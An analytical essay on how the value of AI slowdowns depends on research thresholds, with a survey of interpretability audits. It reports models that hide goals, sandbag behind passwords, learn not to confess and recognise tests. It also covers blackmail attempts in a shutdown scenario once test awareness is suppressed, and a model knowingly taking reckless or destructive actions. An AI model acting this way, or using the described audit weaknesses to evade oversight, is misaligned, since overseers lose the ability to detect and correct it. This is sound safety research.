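### When an audit is good enough to act on

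A threshold can also come from the decision that research informs. If 300 of 1,000 candidate models are misaligned, and an interpretability-based audit wrongly flags 10 percent of the sound ones, the audit passes 630 of the 700 sound models, along with every misaligned model it misses. These numbers are invented because real audits have only been measured in limited conditions.

| Detection rate | Misaligned models caught | Models that pass | Share of passing models that are misaligned |
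|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 90 | 840 | 25% |
| 60% | 180 | 750 | 16% |
| 89% | 267 | 663 | 5% |
| 95% | 285 | 645 | 2.3% |

Before the audit, each model has a 30 percent chance of being misaligned. At a detection rate of 30 percent, passing the audit lowers that chance only to 25 percent. Suppose a regulator clears a model only if the chance is below 5 percent. Doubling the detection rate to 60 percent is a large technical advance, but the regulator still can't clear any models. Once the rate reaches about 89 percent, it can clear every model that passes.

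The detection rate the regulator needs also depends on what share of models are misaligned. If quick fixes had already cut that share from 30 percent to 10 percent, a detection rate of about 57 percent would be enough. Early fixes can therefore lower the threshold that later research has to reach, but researchers would have to know that the fixes had removed hidden misalignment and not just visible failures.

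The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that a small amount of information can have no marginal value. Information helps a decision-maker only if it might change what they do, and a slight change in belief often doesn't change their decision. Unless the information is useless, its value must then rise faster at some later point. Chade and Schlee re-examined this result in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* (2000) and found that it needs fairly strong assumptions.

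The value of a small amount of information depends partly on who chooses it. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, proves that if a decision-maker gets the most useful information of any given amount, the first bit is valuable and returns never increase. Suppose a regulator could gather only a tenth of the information it would need to judge every model reliably. It would do better to examine one model in ten thoroughly than to examine all of them badly. In the opposite case Whitmeyer considers, where the decision-maker gets the least useful information of a given amount, a small amount is almost always worthless.

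Whitmeyer's first result doesn't show that the early months of research are valuable, because a regulator can apply a mature audit to one model in ten, but researchers can't necessarily develop that audit in a tenth of the time. His second result resembles the situation that worries Kokotajlo, because a model that hides its goals influences what its auditors see. It might give them plenty of evidence about harmless matters and none about its goals.

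### Release unless alarmed, or hold until cleared

The same audit can have steady returns if the developer has a different default. Suppose it releases every model except those the audit flags. Out of the 1,000 models, an audit with a detection rate of 30 percent keeps 90 misaligned ones out of use. At 60 percent it keeps out 180, and at 95 percent it keeps out 285. Each extra percentage point keeps out three more, so there is no threshold. If every misaligned model in use had the same chance of causing a disaster, even a weak audit would prevent disasters in proportion to its detection rate.

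This depends on the developer acting on alarms. With a detection rate of 30 percent, the audit flags 90 misaligned models and 70 sound ones, so an alarm means a 56 percent chance of misalignment. A company that would cancel a release only if it were at least 60 percent sure the model was misaligned would ignore every alarm until the detection rate reached 35 percent. So there can be a threshold even when the default is to release, though in this example it comes much earlier.

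When the rule is to hold a model until an audit clears it, the threshold is at 89 percent. A weak audit doesn't make this rule dangerous, because the developer isn't releasing anything. At 89 percent, the developer becomes able to release a model without breaking the rule. Crossing the threshold lowers the probability of catastrophe only if the developer can't hold models indefinitely.

Suppose that when the developer's lead runs out, a rival will release an unaudited model with a 30 percent chance of being misaligned, and that the first model released determines the outcome. If the audit's detection rate reaches only 80 percent by then, the developer holds its model and the world faces the rival's 30 percent risk. If the rate gets just past 89 percent, the developer can release a model with a risk below 5 percent. The last few points of detection therefore greatly reduce the risk. The threshold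 would be much less sharp if the developer abandoned its rule at the deadline and released a model that had passed the imperfect audit.

Proposals to slow down AI also differ in what happens by default. The AI Futures Project has proposed capping the existential risk each leading company may create per month, for example at 1 percent, with outside assessors judging whether a company complies. Gan points out that such a cap fixes the danger and lets the delay vary, while under fixed development dates the danger varies with how productive safety research is. A company under a strict cap has to wait until its evidence is good enough, whereas after a pause of fixed length it can continue whatever the researchers have found.

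In MIRI's first conversation, Yudkowsky says that an AI that discovers a powerful new capability should wait for a person to approve its use, because the person might otherwise be too slow to stop it. This is a sensible way to handle an irreversible danger, but it makes immature research look worthless, since a weak audit can never justify approval. Under the monitoring OpenAI introduced after July, by contrast, activity continues until something raises an alarm, so improvements in detection can help straight away.

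Some of the disagreement about returns may therefore be about the default for releasing models. A researcher who imagines companies releasing models unless something looks wrong will see value in every improvement, while one who thinks companies should need positive evidence of safety will care more about when that evidence becomes good enough.

### Tools that help before they are reliable

The main objection to the threshold view is that immature tools are already useful. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei hopes for an "AI MRI", a scan that would reliably find a wide range of problems in a model. He thinks a lead of one or two years could decide whether the scan essentially works by the time AI becomes transformative, which suggests a threshold. But he also says that interpretability is "not an all-or-nothing matter", because every advance makes it easier to diagnose problems.

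Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once believed that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, but no longer does. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he recommends combining it with other imperfect methods, such as monitoring a model's chain of thought or questioning many copies of the model separately and looking for inconsistencies. Different methods might miss different deceptive models, and using them together would make deception harder and riskier for an AI.

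If the developer in the audit example requires a model to pass three independent audits, each with a detection rate of 60 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, about 19 of the 300 misaligned models pass, along with 510 sound ones. The chance that a passing model is misaligned is then 3.6 percent, which meets the regulator's 5 percent rule, though none of the three audits could have met it alone.

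But if all three audits catch the same 180 misaligned models, the other 120 pass all three. The chance that a passing model is misaligned is then 19 percent, higher than the 16 percent after a single audit, because the extra audits removed only sound models. This is Yudkowsky's point about the seven keys. A model that can deceive one audit may well be able to deceive the others, so a developer would need evidence that its methods fail independently.

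Immature tools can also guide research. A tool that exposes one dishonest model gives researchers an example to study, and one that shows which training changes reduce dishonesty can help them choose what to try next. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) describes how his team moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to work that it can test on current ones. He draws on Anthropic's research into whether a Claude model can tell when it is being tested, where directly adjusting the model's internal activity worked better than more complex methods. He also told 80,000 Hours that he had been won over by probes, a simple way of detecting particular information inside a model.

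People who believe returns have a threshold can accept all this and still expect most of the reduction in risk to come late. Knowledge that guides later research reduces risk only if there is time to finish that research. Using a detector during training is also risky, because the model may learn to evade it, as OpenAI's model learned to leave cheating out of its written reasoning.

This reply is convincing for a model that can hide its goals from every available method. It is much weaker for the less capable systems that would come first, because catching some of them would prevent harm and let researchers learn from them. Nanda expects early transformative systems to be far easier to evaluate and control than superintelligence.

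He also doubts that more time would get researchers to a very high threshold. He suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe, and doubts that either interpretability or behavioural tests will provide that for superintelligence without a substantial breakthrough, perhaps made with the help of AI researchers. If he is right, and a regulator required that standard before allowing superintelligence, human researchers might not meet it even with a long slowdown.

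## What each picture implies for three months, one year and three years

Comparing a three-month slowdown with a three-year one requires numbers, and nobody has measured the most important ones. Calculations can still show which beliefs lead to which answers. Gan's model is a good place to start because it converts research time into a probability of catastrophe.

### A twelfth of the danger each month

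Gan treats catastrophe as a hazard, a monthly rate at which it might happen if it has not happened yet. Adding up the rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H. The probability of catastrophe in that period is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

where e is about 2.718. If the hazard is 0.01 a month for a year, H is 0.12 and P is about 11 percent. The two numbers are close when the danger is small, but H can grow without limit while P can't exceed 100 percent. A risk of 75 percent corresponds to an H of 1.39, and a risk of 99 percent to an H of 4.6.

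H can be thought of as the average number of catastrophes there would be if the world could recover from each one and carry on. With an average of 4.6, the risk of at least one catastrophe is about 99 percent. Halving the hazard, to an average of 2.3, lowers that risk only to about 90 percent.

Research builds up safety knowledge, S, which scales down every later hazard. In any month,

hazard = (danger of having the current model + danger of moving to a stronger one) × e^(−S)

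Each increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard. Cotton-Barratt similarly assumes that if two independent research breakthroughs would each halve a cost, together they would cut it to a quarter.

In Gan's main scenario, a company devotes 5 percent of its computing power to safety research, and S grows by 0.086 a month. Since e^(−0.086) is 0.917, each month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. The hazard halves every eight months, and 36 percent of it is left after a year.

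Gan fitted this rate to a worked example from the AI Futures Project rather than measuring it. The project supposed, "for the sake of example", that the risk is 75 percent at full speed and about 40 percent under a strict safety regime that uses up the American lead. Gan represents that regime as a twelve-month pause at the start of the transition, then calculates how productive research must be for the pause to lower the risk to 40 percent.

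The rate depends heavily on that guess. If the AI Futures Project had written 60 percent instead of 40, Gan's method would give about 3.6 percent a month, and if it had written 20, about 14.5 percent. Besides giving researchers more time, the regime in the example would encourage companies to withdraw misaligned models and to choose safer but less efficient designs. Gan attributes the whole improvement to research done during a pause, so the fit may overstate what research time achieves by itself.

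### Danger ahead and danger while waiting

To value one extra month, Gan compares what its research prevents with what the waiting costs:

value of a month = mA − w

Here m is the knowledge that a month of research adds, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard from staying with the current model for that month.

At the start of the transition, m is 0.086 and A is 1.39, so a month of research prevents about 0.119 of cumulative hazard. Waiting that month adds only 0.002, because the first model in the scenario is not very dangerous yet, so the net reduction is about 0.117. Multiplying this by e^(−H), the 25 percent chance of getting through safely, shows that the first month lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 2.9 percentage points.

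Waiting adds little risk at the start because Gan puts most of the danger at the end. At full speed, the hazard rises from about 0.005 a month to 1.2, and three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months.

A month of waiting helps whenever w is less than m times A. At Gan's rate, the month must add less than 8.6 percent of the danger still ahead. At the start it adds less than 0.2 percent, so research could be almost fifty times less productive and the month would still break even. If research produces no new knowledge, m is zero and the month only adds danger.

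A year of extra research time removes less than twelve times as much danger as the first month does, because each month removes a twelfth of the remaining danger. In Gan's scenario, a twelve-month pause lowers the cumulative hazard from 1.39 to 0.51, about seven and a half times the reduction from the first month alone.

Learning speeds up less than proportionally as a company devotes more computing power to safety. Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power, since a company learns something from studying the models it has released. The other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power spent on safety. Devoting all the company's computing power to safety, twenty times the usual share, makes learning only 2.7 times as fast. If the company pauses for a year and moves the computing power it had used for capability research into safety,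 it learns about twice as fast as usual, and the risk falls to 15 percent instead of 40.

These results assume that knowledge gained on the first model protects all later ones equally well. If half of it becomes useless by the end of the transition, that one-year pause lowers the risk by 44 points instead of 60. The formula also assumes that the company resumes development at the pace it would have kept without the pause, but after a year it will probably have more computing power and could go faster.

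### Rising returns above 63 percent

At the start of the transition all the danger lies ahead, so A equals H. Leaving out the small danger of waiting, one more month lowers the probability of catastrophe by about

m × H × e^(−H)

The first part, m × H, is the average number of catastrophes that the month's research prevents. Preventing one saves the world only if no other would have happened, which has probability e^(−H). The research therefore helps little when H is 4.6, because something else will almost certainly go wrong even though there is a lot to prevent. It also helps little when H is 0.1, since nothing else is likely to go wrong but there is little to prevent in the first place.

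A month of research reduces risk most when the risk is intermediate. The slope of H × e^(−H) is (1 − H) × e^(−H), which is zero when H is 1, a risk of 63 percent. At that level, a month removes 3.2 percentage points.

If the baseline risk is above 63 percent, returns therefore rise at first, even though the research is equally productive every month and has no threshold. Below that level, they diminish from the first month. The next table applies Gan's rate to four baseline risks and leaves out the danger of waiting.

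| Risk with no slowdown | After 3 months | After 12 months | After 24 months | After 36 months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99% | 97% | 81% | 44% | 19% |
| 75% | 66% | 39% | 16% | 6.1% |
| 25% | 20% | 9.7% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 7.8% | 3.7% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

The lower baselines are at least as common among forecasters as the higher ones. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) mentions that the forecasting group Samotsvety put the risk of misaligned AI taking over by 2100 at 25 percent, and that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 percent. He also runs the model from a 25 percent baseline, assuming that a year's pause cuts the risk to 10 percent, which removes the same proportion of the cumulative hazard as in his main scenario.

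Someone who starts at 99 percent can think a three-month slowdown is nearly useless without believing in any threshold. The first three months remove less than two points, while the second year removes 36. The eighteenth month removes about seven times as much as the first. The curve has the same S shape as Yudkowsky's curve for the odds of success, although his is steepest at 50 percent.

For someone who starts at 10 percent, the same research has diminishing returns instead. The first year removes more than six points of risk and the third removes less than one. But every month removes less risk than the first month does for someone who starts at 75 percent, because there is much less risk to remove.

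At 75 percent, each month of the first year is worth almost the same. Each of the first three months removes about 3.1 points, and each of the next nine removes about 3.0. Someone who accepts Gan's numbers has good reason to want a year's slowdown, but no reason to think the first three months are special.

#### Uncertainty about how hard alignment is

Very different beliefs can produce nearly the same baseline risk. Gan's calculation treats a 75 percent risk as a moderate danger that everyone faces. But a researcher might reach a similar figure by believing there is a 75 percent chance that alignment is very hard, with a 99 percent risk of catastrophe, and a 25 percent chance that it is easy, with a 1 percent risk.

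The average risk is then 74.5 percent. At Gan's rate, three months of research reduce it to 73 percent, one year to 61, two years to 33 and three years to 14. The first three months remove about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 9 in the simple calculation. Early research does little because almost all the risk comes from the hard case, where returns rise at first.

A low overall risk estimate doesn't guarantee diminishing returns. If a 10 percent risk means a one-in-ten chance that alignment is very hard, the first three months reduce the risk by about 0.2 percentage points instead of 2.2. The value of a short slowdown therefore depends on how risky the bad cases are, as well as on the average risk.

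#### Research that slows down

Gan's steady rate also doesn't account for how research tends to slow down once teams have done the easiest work. One way to include this is to let S grow logarithmically with total work.

Suppose only one month of earlier work counts towards the problem, and a year's research still adds as much knowledge as in Gan's scenario. The risk then falls from 75 percent to 55 percent after three months, 39 percent after a year, 32 percent after two years and 28 percent after three.

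The first three months now remove 20 points, the next nine months remove 16, and the third year removes 4. Gains are this concentrated at the start only if research slows down very quickly. If we counted ten years of earlier work instead of one month, the results would be close to Gan's.

### A threshold with an uncertain date

Now suppose the risk stays at 75 percent until some technique matures, perhaps an audit that a regulator can rely on, and is 25 percent from then on. If everyone knows the technique will take 18 months to mature, a slowdown of three months or a year would not reduce the risk, while a two-year slowdown would reduce it by 50 percentage points.

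Nobody is likely to know the date so exactly. Suppose researchers know only that the technique will mature some time between 1 and 100 months from now, and consider each doubling of the time equally promising. They think it as likely to mature between months 2 and 4 as between months 20 and 40. The chance that it has matured by month t is then

ln t ÷ ln 100

where ln is the natural logarithm. The chance is 24 percent after three months and 54 percent after a year. Multiplying by the 50 points at stake gives the average reduction in risk. The table below also includes researchers who are fairly sure of the date and expect it between months 9 and 36.

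| What researchers know about the date | 3 months | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Exactly month 18 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Between months 9 and 36 | 0 | 10 | 35 | 50 |
| Between months 1 and 100 | 12 | 27 | 35 | 39 |

With the widest range, the returns diminish. After the first month, each doubling of the slowdown adds 7.5 points, so going from one month to two adds as much as going from 12 to 24. Someone can therefore be sure that the technique is useless until it matures and still expect the early months to be the most valuable on average.

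Cotton-Barratt made this argument in 2014, in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. He considers problems where nobody knows even roughly how much work a solution needs, such as building an economical fusion reactor or proving the Goldbach conjecture. In his model, a problem is completely unsolved until the work reaches some amount D, and solved after that. Because nobody knows D, the expected return on work is a smooth curve. If D is equally likely to fall within any doubling of the work, the expected returns are logarithmic.

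His test for this sort of ignorance is that, for any amount of work X, a person should see at most about a 30 percent chance that the answer lies between X and ten times X. A range of 1 to 100 months fails this test because it puts half of the probability between months 1 and 10. To pass, a range starting at one month would have to extend to about 180 years. Each doubling of the slowdown would still add the same number of points as the last, but a year would add only 16 points instead of 27.

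#### What the average leaves out

After three months there is a 24 percent chance of having gained all 50 points and a 76 percent chance of having gained nothing, so no actual slowdown would follow the smooth curve. A government would need to know which had happened before deciding whether to continue.

If the technique still doesn't work after a year, and researchers could tell if it did, they know that the date it starts working lies between months 12 and 100. The thirteenth month then adds 1.9 points on average, about twice what they would have estimated at the start, so a year without success is not in itself a reason to stop.

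Whether the value of another month eventually rises depends on what researchers believe about very long delays. If they are certain that the technique will mature by month 100, the value of another month falls until about month 37 and then rises. Cotton-Barratt also describes a distribution with no upper limit, in which the chance of success from another month keeps falling in inverse proportion to the time already spent. This seems more realistic for alignment, because nobody can promise that a technique will work within eight years.

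The technique may also be impossible. Cotton-Barratt suggests multiplying the value by the chance that the technique is possible, which lowers the whole curve without changing its shape. But continued failure should make researchers more pessimistic. If they begin with a 30 percent chance that the technique is impossible and otherwise expect it between months 1 and 100, a year without success raises that chance to 48 percent, and three years raise it to 66 percent.

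A known minimum delay changes the curve much more. Suppose a developer must still spend five months retraining its model once researchers have the right idea. A three-month slowdown then adds nothing, while a one-year slowdown still adds about 21 points. Cotton-Barratt makes a similar exception for tasks that combine an unpredictable problem with a long, predictable one. Kokotajlo's claim that most things take more than three months is a strong argument against short slowdowns if he means such minimum times, but a much weaker one if he means only that most things usually take longer.

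### One technique or three

To make a model safe, developers might need a reliable audit, a training method that removes whatever the audit finds, and enough security to stop the model from interfering with either. Suppose each will be ready at an unknown date between months 1 and 100, that the dates are independent, and that the risk falls from 75 to 25 percent only when all three are ready.

The chance that all three are ready after three months is 0.24 × 0.24 × 0.24, or about 1.4 percent. The following table compares this with the case of a single technique and the case where any one of three techniques would be enough.

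| Average fall in risk, in percentage points | 3 months | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Three techniques, any one is enough | 27.9 | 45.1 | 48.5 | 49.5 |
| One technique | 11.9 | 27.0 | 34.5 | 38.9 |
| Three techniques, all needed | 0.7 | 7.9 | 16.4 | 23.6 |

If any one technique is enough, the first three months provide more than half of the benefit the techniques can ever provide, and the third year adds only one point. If all three are needed, the first three months provide almost nothing. The second year adds more than the first, and the third adds nearly as much as the first.

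Requiring several techniques makes the returns come late again, an effect that uncertainty about a single date had removed. With three techniques, the value of an extra month peaks between months seven and eight, then slowly declines. With five, it rises for about four and a half years, and the first year adds only 2.3 points. These dates depend on the assumption that no technique can mature in the first month, but requiring more techniques always delays the gains.

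The returns depend heavily on whether the techniques mature independently. If all three depend on the same breakthrough and mature together, the returns are those of a single technique, whether developers need one or all of them. Shared causes are plausible, since better tools for studying a model's internal workings could improve both audits and training. Alternatively, one technique may be far harder than the others. Cotton-Barratt warns that a single part of a problem may contain nearly all its difficulty, so progress on the other parts helps very little.

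The calculation also assumes that finishing only two of the three techniques is worth nothing, which undervalues measures that help on their own, such as sandboxes.

#### Many small problems

Cotton-Barratt also considers a field with many separate problems, each worth solving on its own. If the problems vary widely in difficulty, and harder ones are not generally more valuable, progress across the field is roughly logarithmic. The diminishing returns here are real rather than an average over possibilities, because each problem has its own threshold and people pass the easy ones first.

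They don't even need to know which problems are easy. In one of his examples, a field has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 percent harder than the one before, and people split their effort equally among the unsolved ones. They have solved 16 after 200 units of work and 58 after 1,000. By then, another unit of work produces about a quarter as much as it did at 200, fairly close to the one-fifth expected if returns were logarithmic.

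This supports the case for the first months if alignment consists of many separate repairs, such as fixing training environments one by one. The result is less accurate near the beginning and end of a field, and it fails if one discovery matters far more than all the others. It also requires the benefits to add up, which they may not if a model can exploit any remaining problem.

*Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, an essay about charitable giving, links the rate at which returns diminish to the range of opportunities available. It mentions that the funder Open Philanthropy treats returns to its grants as logarithmic by default, so that each doubling of spending halves the value of the next dollar. For GiveWell, a charity evaluator, Open Philanthropy used a gentler curve, on which a doubling lowers that value by only about a quarter. Nobody has made a comparable estimate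 for months of alignment research.

### Telling the two pictures apart

One way to compare these assumptions is by the share of the gain from a three-year slowdown that arrives in the first three months. If every month were worth the same, that share would be 8 percent.

| Assumptions | Share of the three-year gain in the first three months |
|---|---:|
| Three techniques at unknown dates, any one is enough | 56% |
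| Research that slows down quickly, baseline risk 75% | 43% |
| One technique at an unknown date | 31% |
| Steady research, baseline risk 10% | 23% |
| Steady research, baseline risk 75% | 13% |
| Three techniques at unknown dates, all needed | 3% |
| Steady research, baseline risk 99% | 2% |
| One technique, expected between months 9 and 36 | 0% |

The two pictures give almost completely overlapping ranges of shares. Steady research with no threshold gives one of the lowest shares in the table if the baseline risk is 99 percent, while a threshold at an unknown date gives one of the highest. Whether researchers believe in thresholds therefore reveals little about how they would value a three-month slowdown. It is more useful to ask how high they think the risk is in the cases that worry them, how confident they are that the crucial techniques will take more than a few months, and whether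 one good technique would be enough.

Tests could show whether imperfect audits fail independently, and a record of how long earlier techniques took to become reliable would narrow the range of dates. The baseline risk is much harder to estimate because it concerns systems that do not exist yet.

The baseline also affects whether techniques seem to depend on each other. Suppose each of three techniques divides the cumulative hazard by four, whatever the others do. If the risk starts at 75 percent, the first technique removes 46 percentage points, the second 21 and the third 6, so the first provides most of the reduction. If the risk starts at 99 percent, the first removes 31 points, the second 43 and the third 18. The techniques are equally effective in both cases, but to someone who puts the initial risk at 99 percent, the first seems incomplete without the second. Two researchers who disagree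 about whether one good technique would be enough may therefore agree about how well it works and disagree only about the initial risk.

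## Whether audits that look inside models are reliable enough yet

Interpretability-based audits are the standard example of a technique that might be worth little until people can act on its results. Researchers have been testing such audits since early 2025, usually by training a model to have a hidden defect and asking auditors to find it. The tests give a rough idea of how well the audits work and what limits them.

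### From activations to a suspicion

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. People cannot understand these numbers by reading them, so auditors use tools to interpret them. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into features, each of which tends to be active when a particular concept comes up. A probe is simpler and is trained to detect one thing, such as dishonesty, using activations recorded while a model was playing an honest or a dishonest character.

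Translating a model's internals into readable features only suggests where an auditor should look. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the researchers trained to be sceptical of AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up. An AI investigator that could only chat with the model discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts, but it succeeded in 8 of 16 when it also had a sparse autoencoder. With that tool, it saw features related to AI governance and criticism of governments, questioned the model about AI policy, and found a bias against regulation that was specific to AI.

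An audit can fail at any of these steps. Another model in the study cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a useful clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Suppose a tool gives a useful clue in 80 percent of cases and the investigator understands half of those clues. Perfecting the tool would then raise the success rate only from 40 to 50 percent.

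### Finding a goal that someone planted

The best-known early test is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues. They trained a model to believe that the automatic graders used in training have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing about this hidden goal. The three teams that could examine its internals and training data found the goal, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

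The result doesn't show how much access to the model's internals helped, because the successful teams also had the training data. A company auditing its own model would have that data too, but an outside regulator might not. All four teams examined the same misaligned model, so the test couldn't show how often they would have wrongly judged an aligned model to be misaligned.

Human auditors are scarce and can't repeat a test once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, to audit 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 planted behaviours, from constant flattery to a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, some with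 only examples of evasive answers and others with penalties for confessing as well. The investigator made 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools, and could name ten possible behaviours each time.

With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The three best tools raised this to between 52 and 58 percent, and none of them looked inside the model. One forces the model to begin its reply with words the auditor has chosen. Another removes the usual chat format and lets the model continue raw text, which may reveal things it wouldn't mention as an assistant.

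The tools that look inside the model helped most where the audit was already easiest. The table compares the average success rate with five such tools to the rate with chat alone.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Effect of internal tools |
|---|---|---:|
| Invented documents | Evasive examples | +6.7 points |
| Example conversations | Evasive examples | about 0 |
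| Invented documents | Penalties for confessing | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Penalties for confessing | −3.8 points |

Extra tools can make an audit worse by wasting the investigator's time. One tool pushed the model's activations toward honesty, which often made the model admit to faults it didn't have. The investigator followed these false leads, and its overall success rate fell to 22.3 percent.

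The three best tools show something like a small-scale threshold. The same techniques added nothing to the AI investigator's success rate when it had to operate them itself, and it never tried raw text completion in two thirds of the attempts where that was available. The techniques became useful once a second AI wrote many varied prompts and ran them all. That took some engineering but no new theory, so a similar jump could come quite early in a slowdown. However, the gain came mostly from models that had learned from documents, and it largely disappeared for models that had learned from conversations and been penalised for confessing.

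The investigator also knew that every model had a planted behaviour and only had to identify it, so the 58 percent success rate is not a detection rate. In the earlier example, where a regulator needed a detection rate of 89 percent, the auditor had to decide whether anything was wrong at all.

### Telling a bad model from an odd one

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, studied whether auditors could catch models that hide their abilities during tests, which researchers call sandbagging (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). One team prepared five models, including three sound ones. The other two did worse on some tests unless the input contained a secret password. To make the task harder, the team gave some of the models harmless but strange habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages while reasoning.

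A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers without retraining any model. It classified only one of the five models correctly and wrongly suspected all three sound ones. The only model it confidently recommended for use was Cedar, a sandbagger that had learned to imitate the mistakes of a weaker model. A regulator who followed this advice would have approved only Cedar, while picking a model at random would have given a 60 percent chance of choosing a sound one.

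The internal evidence about Cedar was correct. Probes for deception gave it high scores on many of the tests, more consistently than for any other model. But the auditors weren't sure what the probes were detecting, partly because double negatives also triggered them, so they largely disregarded the results. They had some reason to, since the probes also raised false alarms about sound models. As the threshold view predicts, better information did no good because nobody trusted it enough to act on it.

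In a second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could retrain the models. They trained Cedar on a single correct solution to a test problem, and its scores rose sharply on many tests. They then raised their estimate of the chance that Cedar was sandbagging from 25 to 96 percent. Overall, the audit improved much less, to two correct classifications out of five. The auditors ran out of time to apply the method everywhere, and they dropped their correct suspicion of the other sandbagger. Some models that weren't sandbagging also improved after the same training, which made them look like sandbaggers.

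Removing sandbagging was easier than detecting it. Training on one correct solution restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, including the one the auditors hadn't had time to retrain during the game. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training for now whenever they measure dangerous abilities. A developer who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to know whether it was sandbagging, so this training partly replaces an audit that doesn't work yet. It might work less well on a model that hides its abilities to further its own goals, because a simple password lock is probably easier to remove.

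The auditors had done much better in a practice game with easier models. They caught one of the two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused none of the sound models. They did far worse when the other team seriously tried to deceive them, so a detection rate means little unless we also know how much effort went into hiding the sandbagging.

### Tools that fail together

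Several weak audits can together meet a strict standard if they miss different models, and AuditBench gives some evidence that they do. When one tool gave the investigator transcripts from Petri, the automated testing program, the investigator succeeded in 41 of 64 attempts to recognise models that defer to users even when the users are wrong, compared with 17 using chat alone. For models that secretly put animal welfare first, the investigator succeeded in 60 of 64 attempts using chat alone and only 37 with the Petri transcripts.

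The tools tended to fail together on the models that were best at hiding. When models had learned from conversations and been penalised for confessing, the average success rate was 22 percent. Nine of the twelve extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none did better by more than 2.1 percentage points. The researchers added tools one at a time, so a combination might have done better. Still, if every tool fails on the hardest models, adding more tools of the same quality will mostly catch models that a single good one would have caught. This favours the threshold view, because reducing the remaining risk would depend on finding a method that works on the hard cases.

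### Words a model has not written

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which lists words that a model is inclined to say but may never write. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activations, h, would change the final layer's activations, at that point in the text or later. They average this over 1,000 texts to get a matrix J. Apart from a rescaling step, the score of each word is then

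word scores = W × J × h

where W is the matrix that the model already uses to turn its final activations into words. Averaging over many texts separates a general readiness to say a word from its role in one particular sentence.

The researchers applied the lens to the model with the hidden goal from the 2025 test by Marks and his colleagues. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 even when the model was only asked to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden goal, and an older tool, the logit lens, found neither in the misaligned model. This is a better signal than earlier tools gave, but the researchers already knew which words to look for. An auditor who didn't know the goal would have to pick those two words out of a list of mostly ordinary ones, such as "chat" and "assistant".

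They also used the lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a publicly released Anthropic model. In a well-known test, the model works as an email assistant and reads emails showing that an executive plans to shut it down that day and is having an affair. As the model read the emails, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threat", and also "fake" and "fictional". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71 percent of them it wrote that the situation was a test.

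The researchers then removed the parts of the activations linked to 28 test-related words and word fragments. The model wrote that it was being tested only 3 percent of the time, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or 7 percent. The original result of zero attempts in 180 runs would normally suggest a true rate below 2 percent, so it was misleadingly good. The model still refused in the other 93 percent of runs, often because it considered blackmail wrong. Nobody would put a model with altered activations into use, so the 7 percent isn't an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would blackmail a real executive.

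The lens made an existing behavioural test more informative, which is the kind of gradual improvement that both Amodei and Nanda expect. But Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the lens would reveal all misaligned reasoning. Behaviour that a model has practised enough might become automatic and bypass the activations that the lens reads. An auditor can therefore learn much more from finding a suspicious word than from finding none.

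False alarms are another difficulty, because a model produces a lot of text. The researchers used the lens to look for unspoken test recognition in transcripts of Claude Opus 4.6 and compared the results with those of another internal tool, which had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions. The lens scored a flagged position higher than an unflagged one about 85 percent of the time. That is decent, but a false-alarm rate of just 1 percent would produce about 940 false alarms alongside at most 198 real cases. Agreement between the two tools also doesn't prove that either is right.

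#### Evidence in release reports

Anthropic now routinely includes evidence from inside its models in system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. In *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Yalvaçer describes how the company searched the activations of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 for signs that the model recognised it was being tested without saying so, then suppressed that recognition to see whether behaviour changed. Anthropic repeated the method for Claude Opus 4.7 in April. Suppressing this recognition increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in any earlier model. The company called this moderately concerning and released the model.

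The system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. This helps diagnose the problem, since better instructions won't stop a model that already knows it is breaking a rule.

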